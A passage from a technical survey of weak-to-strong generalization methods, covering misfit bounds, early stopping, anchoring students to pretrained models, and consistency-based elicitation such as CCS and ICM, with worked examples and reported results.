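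Burns and colleagues suggest a two-step method based on this: fine-tune on the weak labels first, then use a simpler, probe-based method to draw out the truth. The second step is difficult because the 78% figure comes from a probe trained on ground truth. Training the probe on the weak labels would again reward it for reproducing the supervisor's answers. A trusted set might be enough to train it, but the experiment doesn't show how large that set would have to be.

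### The misfit bound

The first section gave the misfit bound from *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* without its proof, which shows more exactly when a capacity limit helps. Let F be the true function, W the supervisor and S the student, and let d(A, B) be the average squared difference between the outputs of two functions. The supervisor's error is then d(W, F), the student's error is d(S, F), and the misfit is d(S, W). Writing F − W as (F − S) + (S − W) and squaring gives

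d(W, F) = d(S, F) + d(S, W) + 2·E[(F − S)(S − W)]

where E is the average over inputs. The bound follows if the last term is not negative.

This is where the assumptions come in: a convex set of possible students that contains the truth, and training that finds the one closest to the supervisor. In a convex set, any weighted average of two functions is also in the set. Now mix a small share t of the truth into the student. The result, S + t(F − S), is still in the set, so it cannot be closer to the supervisor than S is. Its distance from the supervisor is

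d(S, W) + 2t·E[(F − S)(S − W)] + t²·d(S, F)

When t is very small, the t² term is negligible next to the middle one. If the middle term were negative, the mixture would be closer to the supervisor than S, which is impossible. So the term is at least zero, and

d(S, F) ≤ d(W, F) − d(S, W)

If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15.

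A capacity limit shrinks the set of functions available to the student. If the set stays convex and still contains the truth, shrinking it can only increase the misfit, and the guaranteed improvement grows with the misfit. The guarantee no longer holds once the limit excludes the truth. The 72% probe result suggests that training only a linear probe on a pretrained model is too restrictive for many language tasks.

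The theorem doesn't cover early stopping, because a student that stops training early has not reached the closest function in its set. Some of its misfit comes from parts of the task it hasn't learned yet.

A second theorem in the paper relaxes two of the assumptions. If the best function available to the student has an error of ε, and the student is trained on only n labels, the bound gains terms of order √ε and n^(−1/4). Halving the n^(−1/4) term takes 16 times as many labels.

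The extra terms matter in practice. The paper tested the theory on predicting properties of molecules, with a chemistry model called MolBERT as the student and eight smaller models as supervisors. On one dataset, the supervisor with the smallest difference between its error and the misfit, 0.897, also produced the student with the lowest true error of the eight. But that student's error was 1.071, well above the 0.897 that the simple bound would allow. The difference was useful for choosing between students but was not a strict upper limit on their error. Calculating it also requires ground truth to measure the supervisor's error.

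Misfit can also reflect a loss of accuracy instead of a gain. When *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reversed the roles, so that the better model supervised the worse one, the misfit matched the accuracy the student lost. The same happened with the original roles when pretraining data was scarce, because the larger model had then learned the worse representation. A developer therefore can't tell from misfit alone whether a student is rejecting errors in its labels or failing to learn the task.

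The original theorem covers regression with squared error, but most of the experiments involve classification. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the bound to a wider family of losses that includes cross-entropy, again for convex sets. When the student's functions do not form a convex set, the paper proves a similar bound for weighted combinations of k models, with an extra error term that vanishes as k grows. In general, neither full fine-tuning nor LoRA searches a convex set. For example, the average of two rank-8 LoRA corrections can have rank 16. The bound best fits training a linear layer on frozen activations, which is also the method that reduces the student's capacity most.

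### Training time, regularisation and the number of labels

Other theories describe how training itself filters out errors. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) summarises a result by Medvedev and colleagues (2025) on networks whose first layer stays at its random initial values. In these networks, a student much wider than its supervisor needs early stopping to outperform it. According to the summary by Zeinalpour and Najafi, short training keeps the student from fully absorbing the supervisor's errors.

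Linear regression gives a simplified picture of how this works. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most. If the inputs have variance λ in some direction, then after training time t the student has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of what the supervisor's labels contain in that direction. If the task lies in a direction with variance 1 and the supervisor's errors lie in one with variance 0.01, then at t = 3 the student has learned 95% of the task and 3% of the errors. By t = 300, it has learned 95% of the errors as well.

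Medvedev and colleagues assume a supervisor that is already optimally trained. Moniri and Hassani instead ask how the supervisor's own training affects the result. In their first model, both supervisor and student use ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ on the squared size of the coefficients. The inputs vary equally in every direction, so no direction is learned faster than another. The best penalty for the supervisor is

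λ* = noise variance × (number of input dimensions / number of training examples)

With a noise variance of 1, 500 dimensions and 1,000 examples, λ* is 0.5. If the supervisor's penalty is 0.5 or higher, the student can never outperform the supervisor. If the penalty is lower, say 0.1, the supervisor has fitted some of the noise in its training data, and the student can correct for that with its own penalty.

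The right size for the student's penalty depends on the number of weak labels. With more labels than dimensions, any sufficiently small positive penalty lets the student outperform its supervisor. With fewer labels than dimensions, the student has already lost some information. Its penalty must then fall within a certain range, and under some conditions no penalty lets it outperform the supervisor.

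The student in this model only makes up for a flaw in how the supervisor was trained. That might describe a small model that overfitted its fine-tuning data, but it doesn't describe a person with a firm misconception well. A second model by Moniri and Hassani is closer to what researchers hope weak-to-strong training can do. In it, the student's penalty differs between directions, and the student can beat even an optimally tuned supervisor if this penalty suits the task better than the supervisor's uniform one. They argue that better pretraining or a better architecture could give a student this advantage.

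Zeinalpour and Najafi's regression result, that only an intermediate number of weak labels helps, holds without early stopping or a penalty. With m weak labels and inputs of more than m dimensions, the labels determine the student's coefficients in only m directions, and the student keeps nothing of the supervisor outside them. On average, the student retains more of the directions in which the inputs vary most. If these directions carry more of the signal and less of the supervisor's noise, the student improves on its supervisor. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, signal and noise shrink by the same proportion, and the student cannot improve on its supervisor without a penalty.

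In one simulation with 400 dimensions, the student started to beat its supervisor at about 17 weak labels, but the advantage faded as the number of labels approached 400. When more of the variance was concentrated in a few directions, the student needed about 38 labels to beat its supervisor. Beyond the best number of labels, adding more has much the same effect as training longer does in the early-stopping theory.

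Zeinalpour and Najafi find that when a student has more features than its supervisor, whichever is scarcer, labels or student features, determines how much of the supervisor's error passes to the student. Extra labels help when features are scarcer than labels, and a student with enough features beats its supervisor once the number of labels passes a threshold. A student with too few labels or features to recover the signal does worse than its supervisor.

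### When the student can represent the errors

These mechanisms fail if the student can express the supervisor's errors and nothing stops it from learning them. In the regression model of Zeinalpour and Najafi, a student with at least as many labels as dimensions reproduces the supervisor exactly, so the gain is zero. The same happens in their second model when both labels and student features outnumber the dimensions.

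Early stopping can still help a student that can represent the errors, if it learns them more slowly than the task. If it learns them faster, there may be no good moment to stop. In the gradient descent example, suppose the errors lie in a direction with variance 4 and the task in one with variance 1. At t = 0.5, the student has absorbed 86% of the errors but only 39% of the task, so stopping there gives a worse mixture than training to the end.

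Burns and colleagues fear that human errors are easier to copy than a small model's. If so, human supervision could produce this reversed order. A common misconception may take no more training or parameters to learn than the correct answer, which would make regularisation less effective at separating the two. A developer would then have to make the errors harder to learn, for instance by changing the inputs, because limiting the student would suppress the truth as well.

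## Anchoring the student to its pretrained beliefs

Early stopping keeps a student near its pretrained model as a side effect, because a short training run can't move it far. Anchoring does this deliberately, by pulling the student toward the answers it would have given before training on weak labels. This assumes those answers already lean toward the truth, so training should move them only as far as the labels justify. A high-confidence label should overturn a low-confidence pretrained answer, but not the reverse.

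### Adding the pretrained answer to the loss

The most direct version adds a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. Let p be the pretrained model's probability of "yes" on an item, with w and f again the supervisor's and the student's. The student minimises

L = CE(f, w) + β·KL(p ‖ f)

where β sets the strength of the anchor. Apart from a term that does not depend on the student, KL(p ‖ f) equals the cross-entropy CE(f, p), so the two parts combine:

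L = −(w + βp) log f − (1 − w + β(1 − p)) log(1 − f) + constant

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives

f = (w + βp) / (1 + β)

The student's best answer is a weighted average of the weak label and the pretrained model's answer, with the pretrained answer counted as β extra labels. At β = 1, the student's yes-or-no answer matches whichever of the two is further from 0.5. For example, if the weak label is 0.9 and the pretrained answer is 0.2, the student should answer 0.55, which is still "yes". The average reaches 0.5 at β = 4/3, and any larger β changes the answer to "no".

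Like the auxiliary confidence loss, anchoring fine-tunes the student on edited labels, but its second target is fixed and unrounded, so an error that the student picks up early in training can't reinforce itself. If the penalty applies to every item, the anchor keeps its influence as the data grows, and with unlimited data the student converges on the average of the supervisor and the pretrained model. That average can be more accurate than either, but a student that fits it exactly can't improve on it.

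Letting the more confident model prevail makes sense only if more confident answers are more likely to be correct. Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated, meaning that labels given with 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time. A person with a firm misconception would not be well calibrated, because they would give wrong labels with high confidence.

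Both divergences can also run in the other direction. Minimising KL(f ‖ w) + β·KL(f ‖ p) averages the log-odds instead of the probabilities:

log-odds of f = (log-odds of w + β · log-odds of p) / (1 + β)

This is a geometric average, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the example it gives 0.60 at β = 1 and falls to 0.5 when β is about 1.58. The two averages differ most when one model is nearly certain, because the geometric average comes close to letting that model override the other. If the pretrained answer were 0.01 instead of 0.2, the arithmetic average at β = 1 would be 0.455 and the geometric average 0.23. Burns and colleagues briefly tried a geometric mean as a variant of their product loss and saw no benefit, but they averaged the weak label with the student's current answer, which changes during training.

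Choosing β raises the same problem as choosing when to stop. If the supervisor's errors are systematic, a developer who tunes β on held-out weak labels will tend to weaken or remove the anchor.

### Interpolating between old and new weights

It is also possible to anchor a model after training. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned image models as usual and then averaged the weights before and after. Their method, WiSE-FT, uses

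θ = (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁

where θ₀ holds the pretrained weights, θ₁ the fine-tuned weights, and α is the share of the fine-tuned model. At α = 0 nothing has changed, and at α = 1 the result is ordinary fine-tuning.

The method was designed to prevent the loss of robustness that fine-tuning can cause. CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, can classify photographs without further training. Fine-tuning its last layer on ImageNet photographs raised accuracy there from 76.2% to 85.4%, but average accuracy on five shifted versions of the test, such as sketches and unusual photographs, fell from 73.3% to 71.8%. Fine-tuning the whole network and then interpolating between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights improved accuracy on the shifted tests by 4 to 6 percentage points over earlier methods and raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points. On six further shifts, an equal mix of the two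 sets of weights (α = 0.5) beat the fine-tuned model by 1.7 to 23.2 points and lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points on the kind of data used for fine-tuning.

Averaging the weights of two neural networks normally produces a network no better than an untrained one. Averaging works here because θ₁ is fine-tuned from θ₀, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between them. When only the last layer changes, the formula averages the two models' output scores. This is the geometric average from above with α = 1/(1 + β), except that the fine-tuned model replaces the supervisor.

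Much of the method's appeal for weak supervision is that it has a default setting, which could spare a developer a search that needs ground truth. Wortsman and colleagues found α = 0.5 close to optimal across a range of experiments and recommend it when nothing else is known. But *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) found that a middle value was not near-optimal for its own fine-tuning method, possibly because the new weights had left the region that pretrained and ordinarily fine-tuned models share.

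The image results also concern a different failure, in which a model trained on correct ImageNet labels may forget what it knew about other kinds of image. Interpolation evidently preserves this pretrained knowledge, but these experiments don't show whether it removes errors learned from a supervisor.

The negative result that Burns and colleagues report for weight averaging doesn't answer this either, because they tested a different operation. They kept an exponential moving average of the weights during training:

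average after step t = d·(average after step t − 1) + (1 − d)·(weights at step t)

If a moving average with decay rate d starts at the pretrained weights, their share of the average after t steps is dᵗ. With d = 0.99, that share is under 1% after 500 steps. The average therefore mostly smooths over recent training, when the student may already have learned the supervisor's errors. WiSE-FT at α = 0.5 gives the pretrained weights a share of one half, however long training runs.

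### Adding a weak model's learned change to the student

In the 2025 experiments, reverse KL protected a student's confident answers, but the loss Yao and colleagues used has no term for the pretrained model. In 2026, work on models that write out solutions to mathematics and programming problems tested anchoring more directly.

These methods start from on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own solution and training moves its next-token probabilities toward the teacher's at every token (a word or piece of a word). With a weak teacher, this is a very pure form of supervisor imitation, because a student that minimises the loss matches the teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter student's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition fell from 56.7% to roughly 50% after distillation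 toward a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that scored 51.3%.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, keep the student's own base model as the anchor and take from the weak model only what it has learned. They compare a small model before and after reinforcement learning (RL), which here means training on its own attempts with a reward for correct ones. The target for the student is

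target ∝ base × (weak after / weak before)^(1/β)

They show that this target is the best trade-off between following the weak model's change and staying near the base model, with a KL penalty of strength β from the student to the base. The target is again a form of geometric pooling, with a ratio in place of the weak label.

Because of the ratio, the weak model affects the target only through the changes RL made to its probabilities. Suppose the choice is between two tokens, the base model gives the first a probability of 0.2, and RL has raised the weak model's probability for that token from 0.5 to 0.8. At β = 1, the target probability is 0.5. If the weak model had given the token 0.8 both before and after RL, the ratio would be 1 and the target would stay at 0.2.

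Yu and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B as the student. They also tried two pairs that involve no RL. One pair was a 4B and a 0.6B base model, and the other was a single 4B model given a correct hint in one case and a wrong hint in the other. The figures are average percent accuracies over four mathematics and three programming benchmarks.

| Model | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training (8B) | 17.0 | 57.6 |
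| Weak model after RL (4B) | 48.8 | 61.5 |
| Student, plain on-policy distillation | 46.5 | 58.7 |
| Student, anchored, before/after RL pair | 51.8 | 60.9 |
| Student, anchored, 4B/0.6B pair | 23.0 | 58.8 |
| Student, anchored, correct/wrong hint pair | 18.4 | 58.7 |

The anchored student beat plain distillation on both mathematics and code, and it outperformed the weak model on mathematics but not on code. Anchoring may also have protected other abilities. On a test of instruction following, which was not part of the training, the student's score fell from 26.3 to 25.9 with plain distillation and rose to 27.0 with anchoring, though these differences are small.

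When the anchor was too strong, the student learned so little that it did worse than plain distillation, and when the anchor was too weak, performance declined on most benchmarks. Yu and colleagues measured these effects on the benchmarks, which a developer without correct answers could not do.

Feng and colleagues use a different method to reach almost the same target. They use the logarithm of the weak model's before/after ratio as a reward and penalise the student for moving away from its starting point. Their 7B student improved from 56.7% to 63.1% with the same weak teacher that had lowered its score under plain distillation, and Qwen3-4B improved from 72.5% to 77.6%. But the best anchor strength differed between pairs of models. When the anchor was too weak, the student could drift into text to which both versions of the weak model assigned low probability, where their ratio is mostly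 noise. A higher reward sometimes came with lower accuracy.

A comparison by a third group is less favourable. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, ran both methods on one mathematics test and two kinds of puzzle, averaging scores over checkpoints during training. Plain distillation scored 45.7%, Yu and colleagues' method 49.2% and Feng and colleagues' method 37.8%. The two anchored methods have nearly the same optimum in theory, so the details of training must account for much of the gap between them. Park and colleagues were testing a rival method and used the settings from the original papers, although both anchored methods are sensitive to those settings. Their own method scored 60.8%, but it only works where a program can check the student's answers.

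That requirement points to a problem with most of this evidence. In the before/after experiments, the weak model was weak because it was small, but it had learned from rewards for verified answers, so the signal behind its change was largely correct. The experiments therefore show that anchoring can transfer an improvement from a small model to a larger one without the small model's other limitations. They provide much less evidence about a supervisor that is systematically wrong, since an error the weak model learned from RL would be part of the change and would pass to the student.

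Park and colleagues saw something similar with response length. On one puzzle, RL had made the weak model's answers much shorter, so the difference between the models before and after RL included a preference for short answers as well as the useful skill. A student trained with their method stalled at 52.5%. When they used a "before" model from later in RL, after most of the shortening had happened, the student reached 89.5%. The fix worked because they could identify the unwanted part of the change, which is harder with an unknown error.

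### When the pretrained model is wrong

The averaging formula applies equally to the pretrained model's knowledge and its misconceptions. In the earlier example, with a weak label of 0.9 and a pretrained answer of 0.2, an anchor stronger than 4/3 makes the student answer "no", whether or not the supervisor's "yes" was correct. On a yes/no task, anchoring is more accurate than copying the labels only if the pretrained model is right on more than half of the items where it overturns the supervisor's label.

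Anchoring can't correct errors that the supervisor and the pretrained model share. If the supervisor gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.8 and the pretrained model gives it 0.7, the student's probability will be between 0.7 and 0.8 for every β. This is a serious limitation for human supervision, because a model pretrained on human writing probably shares many of its supervisor's misconceptions. Experiments that use small models as supervisors may therefore make anchoring look better than it would be with human supervisors.

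Chess illustrates how a prior can be useful without being correct. The pretraining data for the OpenAI students included games by players rated 1800 or higher. Burns and colleagues note that these games record the moves people played, whereas the solution to a puzzle is the best move. An anchor would probably have helped the chess students that performed worse than their own pretrained model. But it would have held them to a prediction of what a good human player does, including typical mistakes.

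### When the pretrained model has nothing to add

If the pretrained answer is 0.5, the formula becomes (w + 0.5β)/(1 + β), which is always on the same side of 0.5 as the weak label. A label of 0.9 becomes 0.7 at β = 1 and 0.54 at β = 9. The anchored target therefore keeps every mistake the supervisor made and only lowers the confidence of each label. A pretrained model that guesses confidently is worse, because it overrides labels at random and most of the supervisor's labels are correct.

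Uninformative priors do occur in practice. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) reports WiSE-FT results on Camelyon, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images. With α = 0, which is CLIP without fine-tuning, accuracy was 50.5% on the standard test images and 51.6% on shifted ones, close to random guessing.

A pretrained model may also have learned much that its starting outputs don't express. For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues replaced the student's output layer with one that produces a single score, and set its initial weights to those of an arbitrary token. The student's first scores therefore weren't meant to reflect which reply people prefer, and a KL penalty toward them would have preserved nothing useful. To anchor such a student, a developer would first have to get the pretrained model's prediction another way, for instance by prompting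 it to choose the better of the two replies.

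## Consistency and logical constraints

Anchoring compares the weak label with the pretrained model's answer one item at a time, whereas consistency methods compare answers to different but related questions. True answers can't contradict each other, so if a supervisor's labels do, a developer can tell without ground truth that at least one is wrong. For example, a supervisor might prefer reply A to reply B, B to C, and C to A. Penalising such contradictions might therefore push a student away from the supervisor's errors and towards the truth.

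Burns and colleagues (2023) name consistency as one property that a truth-tracking student should have and that a developer could measure without knowing the correct answers. Their examples range from basic logic to cross-examining a model over many prompts.

### Constraints on related answers

Most proposals use some of the following constraints. f is the probability the student assigns to a statement being true, and the last column gives a simple penalty that is zero when the constraint holds.

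| Constraint | Requirement | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A statement and its negation have probabilities that sum to 1 | (f(x) + f(not x) − 1)² |
| Paraphrase | Rewording a question does not change the answer | (f(x) − f(reworded x))² |
| Order swap | Showing two replies in the other order does not change which is better | (f(A over B) + f(B over A) − 1)² |
| Transitivity | If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C | max(0, f(A over B) + f(B over C) + f(C over A) − 2) |
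| Entailment | If x implies y, then y is at least as probable as x | max(0, f(x) − f(y)) |

The transitivity penalty uses 2 because any ranking of A, B and C makes at most two of the three statements true, so their probabilities can sum to at most 2.

Each constraint exposes only some kinds of error. A supervisor who favours whichever reply comes first will violate the order-swap constraint, but one who favours the longer reply will satisfy both that constraint and transitivity, because length gives a consistent ranking. Exposing the length bias requires a different test, such as checking whether the supervisor's preference changes when a reply is reworded to be shorter, or whether the supervisor accepts two long answers that can't both be correct.

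### Contrast-Consistent Search

The best-known method of this kind, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), predates the OpenAI experiments and uses no weak labels. It trains a linear probe on a frozen model's activations using only the negation constraint. Burns, Ye and colleagues, who proposed CCS in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), argued that few features in a language model other than truth would satisfy that constraint.

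CCS turns each yes/no question into two texts, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word. To remove it, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text. The probe then assigns each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training minimises the average over all questions of

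L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1, but a probe that outputs 0.5 for every text also achieves that. The second term, the confidence loss, rules this out by requiring one of the two probabilities to be near zero. It isn't enough by itself either, since a probe that assigns every text a probability near zero would satisfy it.

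| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the third row that gives 0.8, so the answer is "yes".

Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ on every question leaves the loss unchanged, so CCS sorts the questions into two groups without determining which group is "yes". Burns, Ye and colleagues scored both ways of labeling the groups and reported the better result. In practice, a weak supervisor could probably choose the right labeling, since the choice requires only one bit of information.

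"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy on five of the models, leaving out one that had already trained on most of the datasets. Prompting the same five models directly gave 67.2% after adjusting for their bias towards particular answers, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%.

In a smaller test that bears more directly on imitation, Burns, Ye and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt to see whether the model would continue the pattern. Most models did not, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when it was prompted directly. The accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model's activations still distinguished right answers from wrong ones, even though its output copied the errors in its context.

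### Adding consistency to the weak-label loss

A student can train on weak labels and constraints together by minimising

L = Σ CE(fᵢ, wᵢ) + λ·V(f)

where the sum runs over the labelled items, V is the total constraint violation and λ sets its weight. Computing V takes no labels, so it can also include related questions that the supervisor never answered.

An order swap shows what the combined loss does when it works. Suppose a supervisor favours the first reply, and gives "A over B" a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and "B over A" a probability of 0.6 when B comes first. The two labels sum to 1.4. With a very large λ, the student has to answer f to one and 1 − f to the other, and minimising the two cross-entropies gives

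f = (0.8 + (1 − 0.6)) / 2 = 0.6

The student prefers A in both orders. If the supervisor's underlying preference for A was 0.6 and being listed first added 0.2, the position bias has cancelled exactly.

Held-out weak labels are a poor guide to choosing λ, as they are to choosing the strength of an anchor, because a student scores better on them by reproducing the supervisor's contradictions.

### Repairing a cycle

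Most contradictions don't cancel so neatly. Suppose the supervisor gives these three labels:

- A over B: 0.8
- B over C: 0.7
- C over A: 0.6

The three labels form a cycle when rounded to yes or no, so at least one has to change. Reversing a label of probability w increases cross-entropy by log(w/(1 − w)), which is 1.39 for the first, 0.85 for the second and 0.41 for the third. Reversing "C over A" gives the smallest increase and produces the ranking A, B, C.

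If the labels are well calibrated and their errors independent, this is also the most probable ranking. Multiplying the three probabilities for each possible ranking, and rescaling so that the six sum to 100%, gives

| Ranking, best first | Labels it reverses | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C over A | 35% |
| C, A, B | B over C | 23% |
| A, C, B | B over C, C over A | 15% |
| B, C, A | A over B | 13% |
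| B, A, C | A over B, C over A | 9% |
| C, B, A | A over B, B over C | 6% |

Even under these favourable assumptions, the repaired ranking is right only about a third of the time, and "C over A" has a 59% chance of being wrong.

The repair is right only if the supervisor is unsure about the labels it gets wrong. Suppose the true ranking is C, A, B, and the supervisor confidently ranks B above C but labels the other two pairs correctly. The repair keeps the wrong label and reverses a correct one, so the penalty makes the student more consistent but leaves it with one right answer out of three, down from the supervisor's two.

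A penalty on probabilities may also fail to remove the cycle. The three labels sum to 2.1, only 0.1 above the limit, so the student can satisfy the transitivity constraint by lowering them to about 0.77, 0.67 and 0.56. All three still round to yes, so the student's answers still contradict each other. To make the answers consistent, a developer has to apply the constraint to the rounded answers or add a term that rewards confidence, as CCS does.

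### Paraphrase consistency in the OpenAI experiments

Burns and colleagues tested a consistency constraint on students trained with weak labels. The student reworded each input, and an extra loss penalised it for answering the two versions differently. In this preliminary experiment, they found no improvement on the subset of language tasks they tried.

The result is not very surprising, because rewording a question helps against errors that depend on how it is phrased. If a supervisor misunderstands the subject, it will usually give the same wrong answer to both versions, and a consistency penalty won't affect a student that imitates it.

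### Other features that satisfy the CCS loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, disputed the claim that few features besides truth are consistent under negation. Let h be any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, with h = 1 for yes and h = 0 for no. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a consistency loss of [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. Its confidence loss is also zero, because one of h and 1 − h is always 0, so every such property achieves a perfect score.

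A second theorem covers probes that give intermediate probabilities. Replacing both p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 minus their values on any chosen questions reverses a probe's answers to those questions. The loss stays the same, provided that it treats high and low probabilities symmetrically. (The original confidence term does not quite do this, so Farquhar and colleagues used a corrected version.) Therefore, for any set of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers and has the same loss as the starting probe.

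These theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, training 50 probes from different random starting points in each setting. In one setting, they gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews with either "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy at classifying the reviews as positive or negative fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the CCS probes instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

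In a more realistic version, each prompt said whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the actual sentiment poorly. The prompt also made her opinion prominent by describing her as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and for an instruction-tuned model, the result was as clear only when the prompt stated her opinion even more emphatically. But the effect also appeared in a topic-classification task where the prompt described Alice's position only in general terms, without giving her opinion on each item. Almost half of the CCS probes learned her view on the items her position concerned.

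Alice plays the same role here as a weak supervisor. Her opinion and its negation are as consistent as the truth and its negation, so the loss doesn't favor either one, and the probe learns whichever is more prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues expect the same problem in more sophisticated methods, including ones that find a model's simulation of what somebody else knows.

They also question whether the consistency loss contributed much to CCS's performance. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the activations vary most, made similar predictions to CCS without using the loss. They cite an estimate that PCA is 97% to 98% as effective as CCS on the original results.

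### Internal Coherence Maximization

If negation alone identifies too little, a natural response is to require more of the answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, asked that a set of labels be not only free of contradictions but also mutually predictable, so that a pretrained model can guess each label from all the others. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for the labels that maximise

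U = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

The sum is high when the labels all seem to follow one concept that the model recognises. The constraints are that two different answers to the same mathematics or factual question can't both be true, and that "A over B" contradicts "B over A" in comparisons.

The search starts from a few random labels, typically eight. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and resolves any contradictions by choosing the consistent combination with the highest score. It keeps the change if U rises. To escape poor solutions, it also sometimes keeps a change that lowers U, but less often as the search continues.

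Wen and colleagues then trained models on the resulting labels. These are test accuracies in percent. The CCS figures use its best layer and best assignment of "yes" and "no".

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on external labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (solutions to school mathematics problems) | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 (ground truth) |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 (ground truth) |
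| Alpaca (which of two replies is more helpful and harmless) | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 (one human label per item) |
| Which of two blog posts a man wrote | not reported | 79.7 | 80.5 (ground truth) |

Logical consistency contributed less to these results than mutual predictability did. Removing the consistency constraints made the results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA but almost always ruined them on Alpaca, because the search then gave every item the same label, a labeling that is highly predictable. The constraints seem mainly to have excluded trivial solutions like this one, while mutual predictability identified the concept.

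ICM can therefore find only concepts that are already prominent in the pretrained model. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this by inventing a preference for poems that mention the sun and telling the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance. This limitation could help when a supervisor's errors are eccentric, because they would not be prominent in the pretrained model, but it does not protect against errors that are as prominent there as the truth.

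### How much of this is consistency?

A follow-up paper, *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026), raises doubts about what the ICM results measure. It tested the method's parts separately on the same datasets. Showing the model a few examples with random labels was enough to recover 53% to 93% of the gap between prompting without examples and prompting with many correctly labeled ones. Presumably the model could infer from the examples what kind of task it was doing.

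The two most useful parts of ICM were enforcing consistency and bootstrapping, in which the model's predictions from one round serve as its examples in the next. Together they recovered 83% to 100% of the gap. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a possible reason why bootstrapping can replace ICM's compute-heavy search. In its theory, both are ways of favouring answers that cohere with each other.

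Enforcing consistency alone nearly matched training on ground truth for Alpaca and GSM8K. Shrivastava and colleagues took the model's own zero-shot predictions, corrected contradictions by trusting the most confident answer in each group, and fine-tuned on the result. This is the best evidence for logical constraints, although the labels came from the model itself and not from a weaker supervisor.

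Three of their other findings count against the original numbers:

- On TruthfulQA, the consistency check uses the correct labels. It requires two answers to a question to get the same label if their true labels match, so one obviously false answer can reveal the status of several others.
- Using the published code and settings, Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM on the two datasets they tried. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46%. A developer without ground truth would not know to stop at the peak.
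- With about 30,000 training examples instead of about 2,000, training on correct labels improved by around 10 percentage points. The simpler unsupervised methods improved less or not at all, and some collapsed to near chance.

### Stress tests from 2026

All of these datasets are also favourable because nothing in them is more prominent to the model than the correct answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets in which something else is more prominent than the correct answer. They tested CCS, PCA, bootstrapping and several combinations on Llama 3.1 8B.

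In one test, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem. Each prompt also included a professor's answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the distraction was extra punctuation, and within 2 points when it was a change of tense. The larger drop caused by the professor's answer fits the earlier concern that human supervisors may be especially easy to imitate.

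*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) had proposed fixing this problem by grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately, so that a prominent distraction is removed before CCS is used to find the truth. When Canavan and colleagues tried this on the professor prompts, it did not work appreciably better than the original normalisation.

A second dataset, LIAR, contains political statements with two uncorrelated labels, one for factual accuracy and one for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the predictions of every method except ensembles of PCA probes matched its political leaning better than its accuracy. Political leaning was already present in the statements, rather than inserted as a distraction.

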